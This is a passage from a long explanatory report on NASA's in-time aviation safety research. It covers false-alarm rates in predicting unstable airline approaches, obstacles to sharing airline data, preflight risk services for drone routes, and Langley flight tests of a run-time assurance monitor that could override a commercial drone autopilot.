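Dempster-Shafer fusion beats the simple vote at every point, but only by 2 to 4 percentage points, and its best result comes about seven seconds before the crew would make the check themselves, too late for a dispatcher to use. Fusion does worst on excessive speed, the most common of the three problems, where the simple vote did better at 100 seconds. Earlier work on an easier version of the task, which only separated stable from unstable approaches, caught 73 percent of the unstable ones a minute ahead and 86 percent at 30 seconds, with an overall accuracy of about 70 percent in both cases.

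The method's supposed advantage over a neural network is that people can understand its results. The researchers could trace late flaps to one informative set of values: drift, flap position, pitch and roll. But an alert that the scaled pitch value had moved above the scaled flap value would mean little to most pilots. Somebody would have to translate it into terms pilots use, and the paper includes no test of whether pilots find the patterns useful.

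### Why most alerts would be false

A test with equal numbers of good and bad flights makes a detector look much better than it would in service, where bad flights are scarce. Mural, Gn and Bhola (2024), in *Active Learning in Flight Anomaly Detection*, point out that pilots try to fly without anomalies, so the data contain few of them. If p is the share of flights with the problem, r the recall, and f the share of good flights that set off a false alarm, then

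precision = rp / [rp + f(1 − p)]

Take an illustrative detector that catches 90 percent of events and gives a false alarm on 5 percent of other flights. Over 100,000 flights, it would do this:

| | 1 flight in 100 affected | 1 flight in 10,000 affected |
|---|---|---|
| Affected flights | 1,000 | 10 |
| Correct alerts | 900 | 9 |
| False alerts | 4,950 | About 5,000 |
| Share of alerts that are right | About 15% | About 0.2% |

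The detector is equally good in both columns, and only the rarity of the event differs. For half its alerts to be right in the second case, it could give no more than about nine false alarms in 100,000 flights. This is a strong reason to predict unstable approaches rather than accidents, which happen on far fewer than one flight in 10,000.

Late flaps occurred in 0.96 percent of flights, close to the rate in the first column. The published scores for that class imply that the Florida detector caught roughly two thirds of the late-flap flights at 100 seconds and wrongly labeled about one in six of the other flights as late-flap. If those rates held in ordinary traffic, about 4 percent of its late-flap alerts would be correct. This estimate is rough because normal flights made up only a quarter of the test and may produce false alarms at a different rate from the others. Juarez Garcia and colleagues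 list a test on the full, unbalanced data as future work.

Whether 4 or 15 percent is good enough depends on what people do with an alert. A short message reminding a crew of the tailwind places almost no burden on them, and pilots might accept it even if six out of seven turned out to be unnecessary. Going around burns fuel and takes up a runway slot, so an instruction to do it needs far better evidence. Reviewing alerts after the flight also takes time. If the airline in the first column flew its 100,000 flights in a year, it would get about 490 alerts a month. At five minutes each, reading them would take 40 hours, while a data group now has 8 to 10.

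A filter trained by active learning would help with the common problems. If it removed nine in ten false alarms and kept every correct alert, precision would rise from 15 to about 65 percent in the first column, but only to about 2 percent in the second.

### Records that nobody can join

Better data could raise precision more than better algorithms, especially if analysts could match each flight recording with the crew's report on the same flight. In July 2024, Oza chaired a panel of people from the FAA, airlines and manufacturers that discussed why analysts can rarely do this. In their account of the panel, Stephens and Oza describe two obstacles within a single airline. The rules often forbid analysts to connect the sources, and in many cases the records have no common key, such as a flight number, date and time. Suppose an airline has 40 recordings of unstable approaches to one runway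 and a dozen reports in which crews blame late instructions from controllers. Without a key, its analysts can't tell whether any of the reports concern those flights.

Some of this separation protects the pilots who file reports. Kevin Slovinski, who chairs the safety management group at ALPA, wrote in 2025 that many pilots think the reporting program exists to protect their certificates after a mistake. The program's official purpose is to find hazards, and he urged pilots to write with that purpose in mind instead of defensively. A system that matched each report to a recording would give analysts a fuller account of each flight, but it might also make pilots less frank and their reports less useful. ALPA takes part in NASA's project partly to make sure that airlines use voluntary data only for its intended purpose.

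Airlines are also reluctant to share data with one another and with outsiders, which the panel attributed to a lack of trust. Pooling data matters most for rare problems. If five airlines have 20 cases each, each may have too few to learn from, but the combined 100 might be enough.

Federated analysis might avoid this problem. In a typical version, every airline trains the same model on its own records and sends only the model's settings to a coordinator. The coordinator averages them, giving more weight to airlines with more flights, and returns the average for another round of training. No recording leaves the airline. The settings can still reveal something about the underlying data, particularly if an airline is small, and the method only works if all the airlines record the same values in compatible ways. It also doesn't connect reports with recordings inside each company. Stephens and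 Oza say that practical federated systems still need significant research.

ASIAS 3.0, the planned next version of the shared database, would give each airline a secured area where it could run the shared analysis tools on its own data. This would probably help small airlines without a data science team the most.

Even publicly available flight data has faults. Ellis listed dropouts, duplicate tracks, reused flight identifiers and tracks that end in midair. An anomaly detector will flag many of these before it finds any real problem, because faults such as a track that ends at 3,000 feet look like extremely unusual flights.

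### Studying the flights that go well

The methods described so far look for signs of failure. NASA and the Flight Safety Foundation argue that airlines should also study ordinary successful flights, an approach they call learning from all operations. Ellis and colleagues cite figures from observers who ride in airline cockpits. The observers found that almost 60 percent of normal flights encountered adverse weather and that crews had to handle malfunctions on 20 percent. Only 10 percent of flights followed the plan that the crew had entered in the flight computer before departure. Pilots handled these events so routinely that the safety data contained hardly any record of them.

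At an industry meeting in 2023, Immanuel Barshi of NASA estimated that pilots keep a flight safe about 157,000 times for every time human error contributes to an accident. He called that estimate conservative and gave a revised figure of more than 628,000.

Including successful flights as well lets analysts check whether a suspected warning sign is just as common when nothing goes wrong. A late runway change looks dangerous if it precedes 70 percent of unstable approaches, but if it also precedes 70 percent of stable ones, it doesn't help distinguish the two. The more interesting finding might be what the crews of the stable flights did after the change, such as slowing down early or asking for a longer route. An airline could teach these responses to other crews, and they could also be important for automation, since designers who replace a pilot need to know what the pilot was doing.

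Crew intervention is hard to measure, however. Barshi's revision quadrupled the estimate, so the result depends heavily on what counts as an intervention. If a crew slows down early, the recording shows a normal approach and no sign that they prevented anything. Pilots rarely file reports about successful flights. When they do describe a good recovery, Stephens and Oza note, analysts have no shared vocabulary or effective coding method for it, so they can't easily find or count such cases.

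The 2024 panel considered scoring safety continuously from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the boundary of safe operation. Analysts could then study a flight that slipped from 0.9 to 0.6 and recovered, which would not appear in a count of exceedances. But someone would have to define what a score of 0.6 means, and the researchers who developed the idea of studying success have not proposed such a scale.

NASA's researchers suggest a more practical step, rereading the reports that airlines already hold. Most incident reports describe an event that didn't become an accident, often because of something the crew did. An Embry-Riddle review of US airlines, which Stephens and Oza summarize, also recommends that crews hold a short debriefing after routine flights. Both would give analysts more to read, and debriefings would require pilots to trust the airline with still more information about their work.

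### A prototype by 2028

In 2023, NASA finished an earlier project on risks near airports. It began the current project in fiscal 2024 and aims to have a prototype in-time system for airlines by fiscal 2028. The prototype is meant to show the system's potential, so airlines would still have to develop it for everyday use.

The airline partnerships supply much of the data. In 2024, NASA extended its agreement with American to run until 1 March 2026, with the goal of building a real-time tool for the airline's operations center. Envoy signed in August 2024. The plan was to spend the first year applying NASA's algorithms to recordings of go-arounds and unstable approaches, and to add crew reports and cockpit observations later. Envoy is a regional airline that flies different routes and aircraft from its parent, so its data should show whether a method developed at one airline works at another.

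It is uncertain whether the project will meet its date. A NASA page last updated in June 2026 still lists the airline work among the agency's current challenges but does not mention 2028. The White House has asked Congress to cut NASA's aeronautics budget by 34.8 percent in fiscal 2027, to $609.5 million. Airspace and safety research would get $96.8 million, focused on the FAA's new air traffic control system, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026). Congress rejected the previous year's proposed cuts and restored the money in full, as Warwick reports in *NASA Budget Cuts Focus Aeronautics On Flight Research*. Even if it does so again, the project could lose out to work on the new control system, which has a more immediate customer.

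## Checking a drone flight's risk before takeoff

Airline analysts look for risks in the records of many thousands of past flights. A drone company may have few such records, but it knows where and when it plans to fly, so it can estimate a route's risks in advance. Supplemental data services can provide much of the information it needs, such as wind forecasts and population figures. These services are part of the traffic management system that NASA, the FAA and industry are developing for drones in low, uncontrolled airspace.

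NASA has built a set of these services for small drones and air taxis that fly over cities with little human control. *Testing of Advanced Capabilities to Enable In-time Safety Management and Assurance* (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2024) describes how the services automatically check a flight plan and tell the operator which segments are hazardous. The operator can then fly, change the plan or cancel.

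An operator has more time and more choices before takeoff than during the flight. A drone on the ground can wait for the wind to drop, but one in the air can only turn, change altitude or land. But predictions made on the ground are less certain. Gujral, Lee and colleagues point out in *Development of a Safety Hazards Risk Assessment Tool* that a predicted risk may never occur, so the operator has to weigh it against the drawbacks of avoiding it.

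### The trial in Syracuse

In June 2025, NASA tried three of its services inside a commercial product made by ResilienX, an aviation safety company in Syracuse, New York. Researchers at the company's offices used the services as an operator would. According to NASA (2025), they could submit a flight plan, get a risk assessment, and either go ahead or change the plan and assess it again.

NASA describes the three services only as tools for assessing the risks of highly automated aircraft flying low over cities. It does not name them or give figures for how accurate the assessments were, how long they took or how often they led anyone to change a plan.

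The trial had a more modest purpose. ResilienX's chief executive, Andrew Carter, said the contract would let NASA find problems in moving its technology into a commercial product and identify where standards may be needed, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *ResilienX, Inc. Awarded a Phase III SBIR Contract*. NASA reports that the technology is already moving into the company's platform. So the trial showed that the services can run in another organization's software, as they must if operators are to use them, but not that flights that pass the checks are safer than those that fail.

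### One flight plan, step by step

*GroundWatch* (Turner, Quach and colleagues, 2025), NASA's manual for its own ground-station software, describes the process in more detail for engineers who run test flights. Suppose a drone is to carry medical samples from a suburban doctor's office to a laboratory downtown. Young, Ancel and colleagues (2020) used the same scenario in *Architecture and Information Requirements to Assess and Predict Flight Safety Risks* to work out what information such a flight needs.

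The operator starts by choosing the drone and setting its limits, such as maximum wind speed and minimum battery charge. The operator then selects the date and time, ideally within the next five to seven days so that the weather forecast covers the flight. The wind service colors the map yellow where the forecast wind is at the drone's limit and red where it exceeds it, in layers up to 100 meters high. The radio service does the same for interference on the frequencies the drone uses.

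The operator then loads the route and sees whether it crosses any of the colored areas. The remaining services check the route itself for battery use, obstacles, people on the ground and satellite navigation.

Fixing one problem can create another. Suppose tall buildings hide too many satellites along one street, and the operator moves the route two blocks over. The flight is now longer and goes past different buildings and over different people, so the operator has to run the battery, obstacle and casualty checks again. Once a route passes every check, the operator uploads the plan to the drone. If no route passes, the operator can pick another time or cancel.

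| Service | Main inputs | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | Forecast, drone's wind limit | Where the wind reaches the limit | Yellow or red areas |
| Radio interference | Drone's frequencies, signal data | Where other signals could disrupt the drone's radio link | None, low, moderate or excessive |
| Satellite navigation | Route, satellites needed | Satellites visible at each point | Good, marginal or degraded |
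| Obstacles | Route, map of buildings and trees, minimum distances | Extra room beyond the minimum | 0 to 100 percent |
| Battery | Battery model, route, reserve | Where the charge reaches the reserve, and the chance of running out | Points on the route and a probability |
| People on the ground | Route, altitude, wind, population | Where a disabled drone would land and the risk to people there | Points above the operator's limit |

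The table combines features of two NASA prototypes. In the GroundWatch release that Turner and colleagues describe, the battery and obstacle checks don't work yet, but NASA's dashboard for fleet managers has both. The dashboard also predicts congestion at landing sites, because a drone with a small battery can't wait long for a parking spot.

The obstacle score is the simplest. If d is the distance to an obstacle and m is the minimum distance the operator allows, the margin is (d − m) / m, limited to a range of 0 to 100 percent. With a 10-foot minimum, a route that passes 15 feet from a building has a margin of 50 percent.

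Satellite navigation is harder to score because its accuracy depends on the satellites' positions in the sky as well as their number. GroundWatch also lets the operator set a maximum for the horizontal dilution of precision, which measures how much the satellites' arrangement magnifies errors. If the error in measuring the distance to each satellite is 3 meters, a value of 1.5 gives a horizontal position error of roughly 4.5 meters, and a value of 5 gives 15 meters. In either case, a drone following a route 10 feet (3 meters) from a wall could hit it, even if the route passed the obstacle check.

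A green result means only that the flight is within the limits its operator chose. In one demonstration, Turner and colleagues set the minimum number of satellites at 50, far more than a receiver needs, and warnings appeared along the route. A careless operator could turn a poor route green by setting the minimum too low.

### Estimating the risk to people on the ground

The casualty service calculates where the drone would land after a failure at each point along its route. It accounts for altitude and wind because the drone may not land directly below the point where it failed. For example, a drone that falls from 100 meters at 15 meters per second takes almost 7 seconds to reach the ground. In that time, a wind of 10 meters per second could carry it nearly 70 meters sideways, from above an empty parking lot into a busy street.

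Gujral and colleagues don't give the service's formula, but a simple estimate of casualties per flight hour needs only a few quantities:

- λ is the number of failures per flight hour that bring the drone down.
- ρ is the number of people per square meter where it lands.
- A is the area in which the falling drone would hit somebody.
- s is the share of people sheltered by buildings or vehicles.
- h is the chance that a person who is hit is harmed.

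If people are spread evenly, the average number in the impact area is ρA. Of these, ρA(1 − s) are exposed. Multiplying by h gives the expected casualties per crash, and multiplying by λ gives the expected casualties per flight hour:

R = λ × ρA(1 − s) × h

Suppose a drone crashes once every 10,000 flight hours and has an impact area of 10 square meters. It flies over a district with 4,000 people per square kilometer, or 0.004 per square meter, so the impact area contains an average of 0.04 people. If three quarters of them are sheltered, 0.01 are exposed. If each exposed person has a 50 percent chance of harm, the average is 0.005 casualties per crash, or one in every 200 crashes. At one crash per 10,000 hours, that is 5 casualties in 10 million flight hours. If each delivery takes 12 minutes, it is one casualty in 10 million deliveries.

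The same formula can compare routes. Suppose the medical delivery takes 12 minutes and spends half a minute of that over an open-air market with 50,000 people per square kilometer, none of them sheltered. The market adds about 2 casualties per 10 million flights, twice as many as the rest of the route. A detour that avoids the market but makes the flight three minutes longer would cut the total from about 3 to 1.25, provided the battery has enough charge.

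Because the formula multiplies its inputs, an error in any of them carries straight through to the answer:

| Changed assumption | Casualties per 10 million flight hours |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Twice as many people | 10 |
| Half of people sheltered instead of three quarters | 10 |
| Nobody sheltered | 20 |
| One failure in 1,000 hours | 50 |
| One failure in 1,000 hours and twice as many people | 100 |

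Population data can easily be off by a factor of two or more. A census counts people where they live, so it can badly underestimate how many are in a business district at noon, and it doesn't record the crowd at a street fair.

The failure rate is probably a bigger problem for new drones. If a company has had one failure in 10,000 hours, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 400,000 hours to one in 1,800. The casualty estimate could then be anywhere from 0.1 to 28 per 10 million hours, even if every other input were exact. To show with 95 percent confidence that failures are no more common than one in 10,000 hours, the company would need to fly about 30,000 hours without a failure, or 150,000 of the 12-minute deliveries.

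Comparisons between routes are more reliable than estimates of a single route's risk. The same drone would fly either route, so its failure rate cancels out. An operator can be fairly confident that the route avoiding the market is safer without knowing whether either route is safe enough.

This shortcut stops working when one route makes a failure more likely. At one failure in 10,000 hours, the chance of a failure during a 12-minute flight is 1 in 50,000. If a longer route also carries a 1 percent chance that the battery runs out and the drone falls, a crash is about 500 times as likely. A low-battery landing would prevent most such crashes, but separate green and yellow boxes can still mislead an operator because they don't show how the risks combine. A casualty estimate with a fixed failure rate doesn't show this either. NASA has also tested onboard software that tracks a set of risk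 measures together during the flight (Ancel, 2024).

### Predicting when the battery will run out

A battery has no equivalent of a fuel gauge. Kulkarni, Schumann and Roychoudhury's *On-board Battery Monitoring and Prognostics for Electric-Propulsion Aircraft* explains that the remaining capacity depends on age, temperature, past charging cycles and the current the motors draw. Voltage alone is a poor guide because it drops under a heavy load and partly recovers afterward. Batteries are heavy for the energy they hold, so a drone can't easily carry a large reserve.

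The method first estimates how much charge is left in the drone's battery. A model of the battery's chemistry predicts the voltage from the measured current, and the software compares this prediction with the measured voltage. If the model predicts 15.2 volts and the sensor reads 15.0, the battery probably holds less charge than estimated, so the software lowers its estimate. The size of the correction depends on the assumed accuracy of the model and the sensor. This technique, called an unscented Kalman filter, repeats the correction throughout the flight.

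The software then uses the flight plan to predict how much power the rest of the flight will take. It calculates the power for each leg from the aircraft's weight, speed, climb and turns and the wind, then multiplies it by the leg's expected duration. Because the future load is uncertain, the software repeats the calculation many times with slightly different loads. Each run ends when the predicted voltage falls to the minimum, and together the runs give a probability distribution for the remaining flight time.

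A simplified example shows why the distribution matters. A battery with 5 amp-hours left will last 15 minutes at 20 amps, which is enough if the rest of the flight takes 13 minutes. But if the average current has a standard deviation of 4 amps, as Kulkarni and colleagues assumed in one test, there is about a 22 percent chance that it will exceed 23 amps and drain the battery before the drone lands.

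In a test where the load changed every two minutes, the model predicted the voltage fairly accurately. It left out temperature, which the researchers thought might explain some of the error. Operators most need to know the remaining flight time, but the researchers did not report the error in that prediction, so operators cannot tell whether a predicted two-minute margin is enough.

Before takeoff the motors draw no current, so the software can't yet correct itself against measurements under load, and the service relies on stored data about the particular battery. Neogi (2025), in *In-time aviation safety management systems for increasingly autonomous wildland firefighting operations*, lists the service's inputs as the battery's identity and model parameters, the flight plan and an alert threshold. GroundWatch asks the operator to confirm which batteries are on board before uploading the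 mission. This is a sensible precaution because an old battery recorded as new would make the prediction too optimistic.

Kulkarni and colleagues also simulated an 18-kilogram electric airplane that had to fly past a mountain and reach its destination with at least 3,000 seconds of battery life left. It could fly 26.5 kilometers over the top, or 32 kilometers around the mountain at either 60 or 40 knots. Before takeoff, all three options looked possible, though the fast route around was risky. After 400 seconds of flight, just before the airplane had to choose, only the slow route around still met the requirement. A plan approved before takeoff could therefore have failed the same check less than seven minutes into the flight.

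### Hazards that the services miss

NASA has also compared its existing tools with a full list of 29 hazards for a planned demonstration in which drones and crewed aircraft would fight wildfires together (Revolinsky, Dill and colleagues, *In-time Safety Management Capabilities for Wildland Fire Management Aircraft Operations*). Experts scored how well the tools could monitor, assess and mitigate each hazard before, during and after a flight, from 1 for low coverage to 10 for full coverage. Each score was for the tool that covered the hazard best.

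No single tool fully addressed any of the hazards. The scores before takeoff for the hazards discussed above were middling:

| Hazard | Monitor | Assess | Mitigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people on the ground | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Loss of navigation | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Hitting a building or other obstacle | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Loss of electrical power | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Radio interference | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Ordinary weather, such as wind | 6 | 4 | 4 |

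The scores for mitigating these six hazards during the flight were only 2 or 3. The highest score in the study was 9, for keeping aircraft inside their approved airspace.

NASA had done no research on monitoring 11 of the 29 hazards, assessing 13 of them, or mitigating 14. Some of these gaps involve hazards that matter mainly near a fire, such as smoke and the violent weather that large fires create. Others involve hazards that matter anywhere, including loss of propulsion, structural damage, birds, and a remote pilot who is tired or distracted. The medical delivery drone could pass every check in GroundWatch and still crash because a motor failed.

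The scores are expert judgments about tools that NASA designed for cities and had not yet adapted to wildfires, so a low score doesn't mean a tool works badly over a city. Revolinsky and colleagues did not survey commercial products, which may fill some of the gaps. A drone operator could still use the list to see which risks need a different safeguard, such as a motor inspection or a parachute.

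### Old data, bad data and who is responsible

Missing information and unreliable data were two of the hazards with no coverage score. They are especially problematic for supplemental data services, because even a sound calculation will give a wrong answer if the wind forecast is old or the building map is incomplete.

The inputs go out of date at different rates. If the operator plans Friday's medical delivery on Monday, the wind forecast will probably have changed by the day of the flight. The building map may be months old and lack a new construction crane. Gujral and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment on the day of the flight, since wind, airspace restrictions and obstacles can all change daily. Repeating it only helps if the suppliers have updated their data. Turner and colleagues' software doesn't let users add their own building data, so an operator who sees the crane can't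 add it to the service's map.

Several companies may also exchange data about the same flight. sUAS News' *ResilienX Publishes White Paper Highlighting Results from FAA R&D Project* (2025) reports that a project ResilienX carried out with the FAA found difficulties in exchanging and synchronizing data between companies that manage drone traffic and those that supply supplemental data. If one company uses the 9:00 wind forecast and another uses the 10:00 forecast, they may disagree about whether the same route is safe.

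Software can catch some of these faults. ResilienX offers a program that monitors the health, integrity and performance of outside services, which should help detect when a supplier stops responding or sends data late. It is much harder to detect a population estimate that is far too low but arrives on time and in the right format. An empty hazard map is also ambiguous unless the service distinguishes places with no hazard from places with no data.

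A later onboard check might not catch the error either. In Young and colleagues' concept, the operator loads the services' information onto the drone, and the onboard monitor bases its own assessments on it. If the crane is missing from the map before takeoff, it will still be missing during the flight unless the drone has a sensor that can detect it.

Young and colleagues would have the operator connect only to authorized suppliers and check that their data are valid when they arrive. An operator can check the date, the area covered and whether anything is missing, but has no practical way to recount the people in a city or rerun a weather model. A fair division would hold the supplier responsible for the quality of its data and the operator for the limits and the decision to fly. A regulator could support that division by approving suppliers. Both companies would also need to record the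 data and limits they used, or investigators could not tell whose mistake led to a crash.

Even with good records, one bad flight doesn't prove a forecast wrong. If a battery service gives each of 1,000 flights a 5 percent chance of landing below its reserve, about 50 should land below it. If 150 do, the service is far too optimistic. Young and colleagues want operators to send their recordings to the suppliers after every flight, which would make this test possible.

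Casualty forecasts can't be tested in the same way. At the rate in the earlier example, a casualty would occur on average once every 2 million flight hours, so a supplier would have to test the forecast's inputs separately by counting people on the streets, measuring where falling drones land, and collecting failure reports from many operators. Drone companies would have to share their failure records, much as airlines do through ASIAS.

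## NASA's flight tests of an independent onboard monitor

Between 2021 and 2023, NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia flew a small drone with an extra computer to detect hazards that preflight checks can't rule out, such as losing a motor or drifting toward a building. The computer could order the autopilot to stop, divert or land. The autopilot was an ordinary commercial product without high-level safety certification. NASA based the design on run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor checks a complex, less trusted controller and can override it.

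### How a simple monitor can make up for an unproven autopilot

Aviation normally relies on design-time assurance, in which engineers show that a system is safe before it enters service. In commercial aviation, they may have to show that a failure will occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which is extremely difficult for a large autopilot program and even harder for one that uses machine learning. The standards body ASTM (2021) describes run-time assurance as an alternative or a supplement. In run-time assurance, a monitor disconnects the complex software and starts a recovery function if it finds that the software is malfunctioning or steering the aircraft into danger.

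Engineers then have the much smaller task of showing that the monitor detects danger in time and that the recovery works, whatever the autopilot does. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, add that this proof remains valid when the main controller changes, which would help companies that update their software often. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, since run-time assurance is meant to add to that confidence, not replace it.

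The monitor needs a definition of safety that looks ahead. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall, but it can't stop in time. They distinguish the constraint set, which contains every situation that breaks no rule at the moment, from the safe set, which contains only those from which the vehicle can keep obeying the rules. If x(t) is the vehicle's state at time t and S is the safe set, then

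if x(t₀) is in S, x(t) is in S for every later t

Whether this holds depends on the backup action. Suppose a drone is flying straight at a wall at speed v, can brake at a rate a, and must stay at least m meters from the wall. It needs v²/2a meters to stop, so it is in the safe set only if its distance d is at least m + v²/2a. The monitor also takes some time τ to notice the problem and act, and the drone covers vτ meters meanwhile. The monitor should therefore take over when

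d ≤ m + vτ + v²/2a

This rule is called the switching condition. With a 3-meter minimum, a one-second delay and braking at 2.5 meters per second squared, a drone flying at 5 meters per second must start braking 13 meters from the wall. At 10 meters per second, it must start 33 meters away. A monitor that acts later can't prevent the collision, and one that acts much earlier interrupts flights unnecessarily.

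The backup action must be safe from the moment the monitor switches to it, and must stay safe after the drone completes it. Diverting to a safe landing site is a bad backup if the drone has to fly into the wall to reach it. Hovering keeps a drone away from the wall but drains its battery, so someone has to take another action within minutes, whereas a drone that has landed in an empty field can stay there.

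Some fighter jets already carry a system of this kind, which can override the pilot. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and his aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. He did not respond to a recorded warning to pull up or to his instructor shouting over the radio. The automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to NASA slides from about 2020, the system had saved nine lives. A drone over a city may need a different response for each hazard, rather than the single, well-understood maneuver that works for a fighter diving at the desert.

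### What the Langley monitor watched

The test aircraft was an octocopter, a drone with eight electric motors. Ancel, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, describe separate programs that each watched one kind of hazard and recommended a response:

| Hazard | Condition that triggers a response | Response |
|---|---|---|
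| Building or tree | Less than 50 feet away | Hover |
| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight time left | Land now |
| Poor satellite navigation | Failure levels of 6 satellites and 10 meters of position uncertainty | Land now |
| Lost link to the pilot's controller | Control pulse shorter than 950 microseconds | Land at an assigned place |
| Leaving the approved area | Drone would fall across the boundary if it lost power | Land now |
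| Loss of control | Combination of likelihood and harm to people below | Depends on the risk table below |

To land at an assigned place, the drone climbs to a preset altitude, flies directly to the nearest planned landing point and descends. To "land now", it descends where it is.

Moore and colleagues explain some of these limits. A receiver needs four satellites to fix its position, so the team set the failure level 50 percent higher, at six, and the warning level at eight. They chose the 200-second limit because it had worked with their standard batteries. Other limits came from old flight logs and interviews with experts. These limits are reasonable for a test, but another drone would need its own.

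The 50-foot (15.2-meter) limit is simple to check, but it isn't a true switching condition because it ignores speed and direction. With the braking figures used earlier, it would be enough at 5 meters per second but far too short at 10. It would also needlessly stop a drone flying slowly parallel to a building. The software compared the drone's position with the map twice a second, and the whole monitor produced an output at least once a second, so assuming a one-second delay is realistic.

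Safeguard, the system that enforces the boundary, comes closer to the theory. It runs on its own isolated hardware and calculates five times a second where the drone would come down if all power failed at that moment. The calculation uses speed, altitude and direction, so a fast drone gets a warning farther from the boundary than a slow one. Safeguard normally responds to a critical warning by ending the flight, which matches the fall it has calculated. In the Langley tests, it instead sent a landing command to the commercial autopilot. A landing is gentler than a crash, but it depends on the autopilot carrying it out properly, so the calculation no longer guarantees that the drone will stay inside the boundary.

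Ancel, Young and colleagues (2022) report in *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* that the monitor's Safeguard component met the standard NASA applies to safety-critical software on uncrewed spacecraft. The team was using a lower, non-safety-critical standard to develop the programs that assessed risk and selected responses. Those programs could also command the autopilot in the later flights, so only part of the monitor had the high assurance that the theory calls for.

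### Choosing one response

Loss of control was the hardest hazard to assess because no single reading measures it. The software estimated its likelihood from the wind speed and the health of the autopilot, motors and battery. It used a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each combination. NASA's experts chose the probabilities for loss of control. One faulty motor out of eight produced only a warning, and two or more counted as a failure of the propulsion system.

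The software separately estimated the chance that the drone would injure or kill somebody if it fell, using the same kind of casualty model as the check before takeoff. It then looked up the response in this table:

| Likelihood of losing control | Casualty chance under 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Land now | Land now | Land now | Land now |
| 10–50% | None | Assigned place | Assigned place | Land now |
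| 1–10% | None | Assigned place | Assigned place | Assigned place |
| Under 1% | None | None | None | Ask the ground operator |

Engineers can inspect and test all 16 cells of the table, which is an advantage in a monitor that people are supposed to trust. But because the categories are wide, the table sometimes ranks a smaller risk above a larger one. A drone with a 0.9 percent chance of losing control and a 70 percent chance of hurting somebody if it does has a combined risk of 0.63 percent, and the monitor does nothing. With chances of 1 and 25 percent, the combined risk is only 0.25 percent, yet the monitor diverts the drone.

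The casualty chance can also lead to an odd choice of landing place. When the likelihood of losing control is 10 to 50 percent, the drone diverts if the crowd below is moderately dense but descends on the spot if it is very dense. A controlled descent is probably better for the people underneath if the drone is about to fall, but if it is still flying normally, it would be safer to move away from them first.

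When several hazards occur together, a program called Contingency Select and Trigger selects the most urgent recommendation and ignores the others. Landing immediately ranks first, landing at an assigned place second, and hovering third. If there are no alerts, the program sends no command and the flight continues.

Before sending a command, the program checks that the autopilot can carry it out. The drone may hover only if the autopilot reports that its navigation and velocity data are healthy. To land at an assigned place, the drone also needs valid coordinates for that place. It may land immediately in any state, even when navigation fails. To resume the original route, it needs healthy data, a valid route and the pilot's permission, given with the throttle. The check never had to block a command during the test flights, and the team tested its logic in the laboratory instead.

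### Flights with the monitor disconnected

The team first tested the software by replaying altered recordings of earlier flights. They ran the Bayesian network on 92 combinations of conditions, chosen to cover its possible outcomes without repetition. The first run exposed a design error. After they fixed it, all 92 cases gave the expected result.

The team then made 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022 with the monitor disconnected from the autopilot. The monitor recorded the commands it would have sent, and the team compared them with the expected responses. Most of the buildings and crowds were computer data laid over an empty test range, so the drone could approach a simulated tower without any risk of hitting a real one.

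On 16 March 2022, the drone flew a triangular route of about 1.6 kilometers that imitated the departure and arrival of an air taxi. The team had adjusted the limits to set off several alerts:

| Situation | Response the monitor selected |
|---|---|
| Assumed strong wind, with a 31% casualty chance | Land at an assigned place |
| Same wind, but a roof would protect the people below; building 55 feet away | None |
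| Building 15 feet away | Hover |
| Between two buildings, with the battery estimate under 120 seconds and a 71% casualty chance | Land now |
| Near another building and across the boundary, with the battery estimate still low | Land now |

The monitor followed its rules at each point. Still, Ancel and colleagues noted that the battery estimate needed more calibration to represent a full battery and to remove noise. Had the monitor been connected, the drone could have landed between two buildings because of that estimate. Recording commands before carrying them out is a simple way to find this kind of problem.

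### Flight 097

From July 2022 to October 2023, the team flew 54 more flights with the monitor connected. The pilot could use a switch to disconnect the monitor from the autopilot at any time. On a typical flight, the monitor detected a hazard and commanded a response. The pilot then disconnected the monitor, moved the drone past the hazard and reconnected the monitor, so the team could test several hazards on one flight.

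Flight 097 followed a triangular route inside the Safeguard boundary, a triangle with sides of about 600 meters. On the bottom side, the drone passed some low buildings and small crowds without an alert. It then came within 50 feet of a virtual building, and the monitor made it hover. The pilot disconnected the monitor, flew on to the next corner and reconnected it. Within a few seconds the drone was too close to another building, and the monitor made it hover again.

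The next alert came more than a minute later, when the drone approached a dense virtual crowd. The risk table called for landing at an assigned place, but the drone was also near a building, which called for hovering. The monitor selected the assigned landing because it ranked higher. This was probably a good choice because a diversion starts with a climb and would have taken the drone above the building and away from the crowd. The pilot took over before the drone completed the diversion.

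About half a minute later, the pilot reconnected the monitor while the drone was in a narrow gap between two virtual buildings, above an even denser crowd. The monitor was already recommending a hover because of the buildings and an immediate landing because of the crowd. It commanded the landing, and the drone began to descend. The pilot took back control within seconds, and the drone flew on to its planned landing point.

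The monitor worked as designed, but the design is hard to defend in this situation. A real drone following the same command would have descended between two buildings into the densest crowd on the route. Its motors and autopilot were healthy, and the high likelihood of losing control was due entirely to the assumed wind. Climbing away would have addressed both hazards, but the monitor compared only the urgency of the recommendations. It didn't check whether the response it chose would make the other hazard worse or endanger the people it was meant to protect.

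### Two real problems on flight 115

Flight 115 was similar, with six responses from the monitor, but it also had two problems that were not part of the virtual city. As the drone neared a building, the signal between it and the ground station briefly weakened. The commercial autopilot has its own rule for a weak signal, and it started flying to a landing point before the monitor reacted to the building. The pilot made the drone hover and waited about a minute for the signal to recover.

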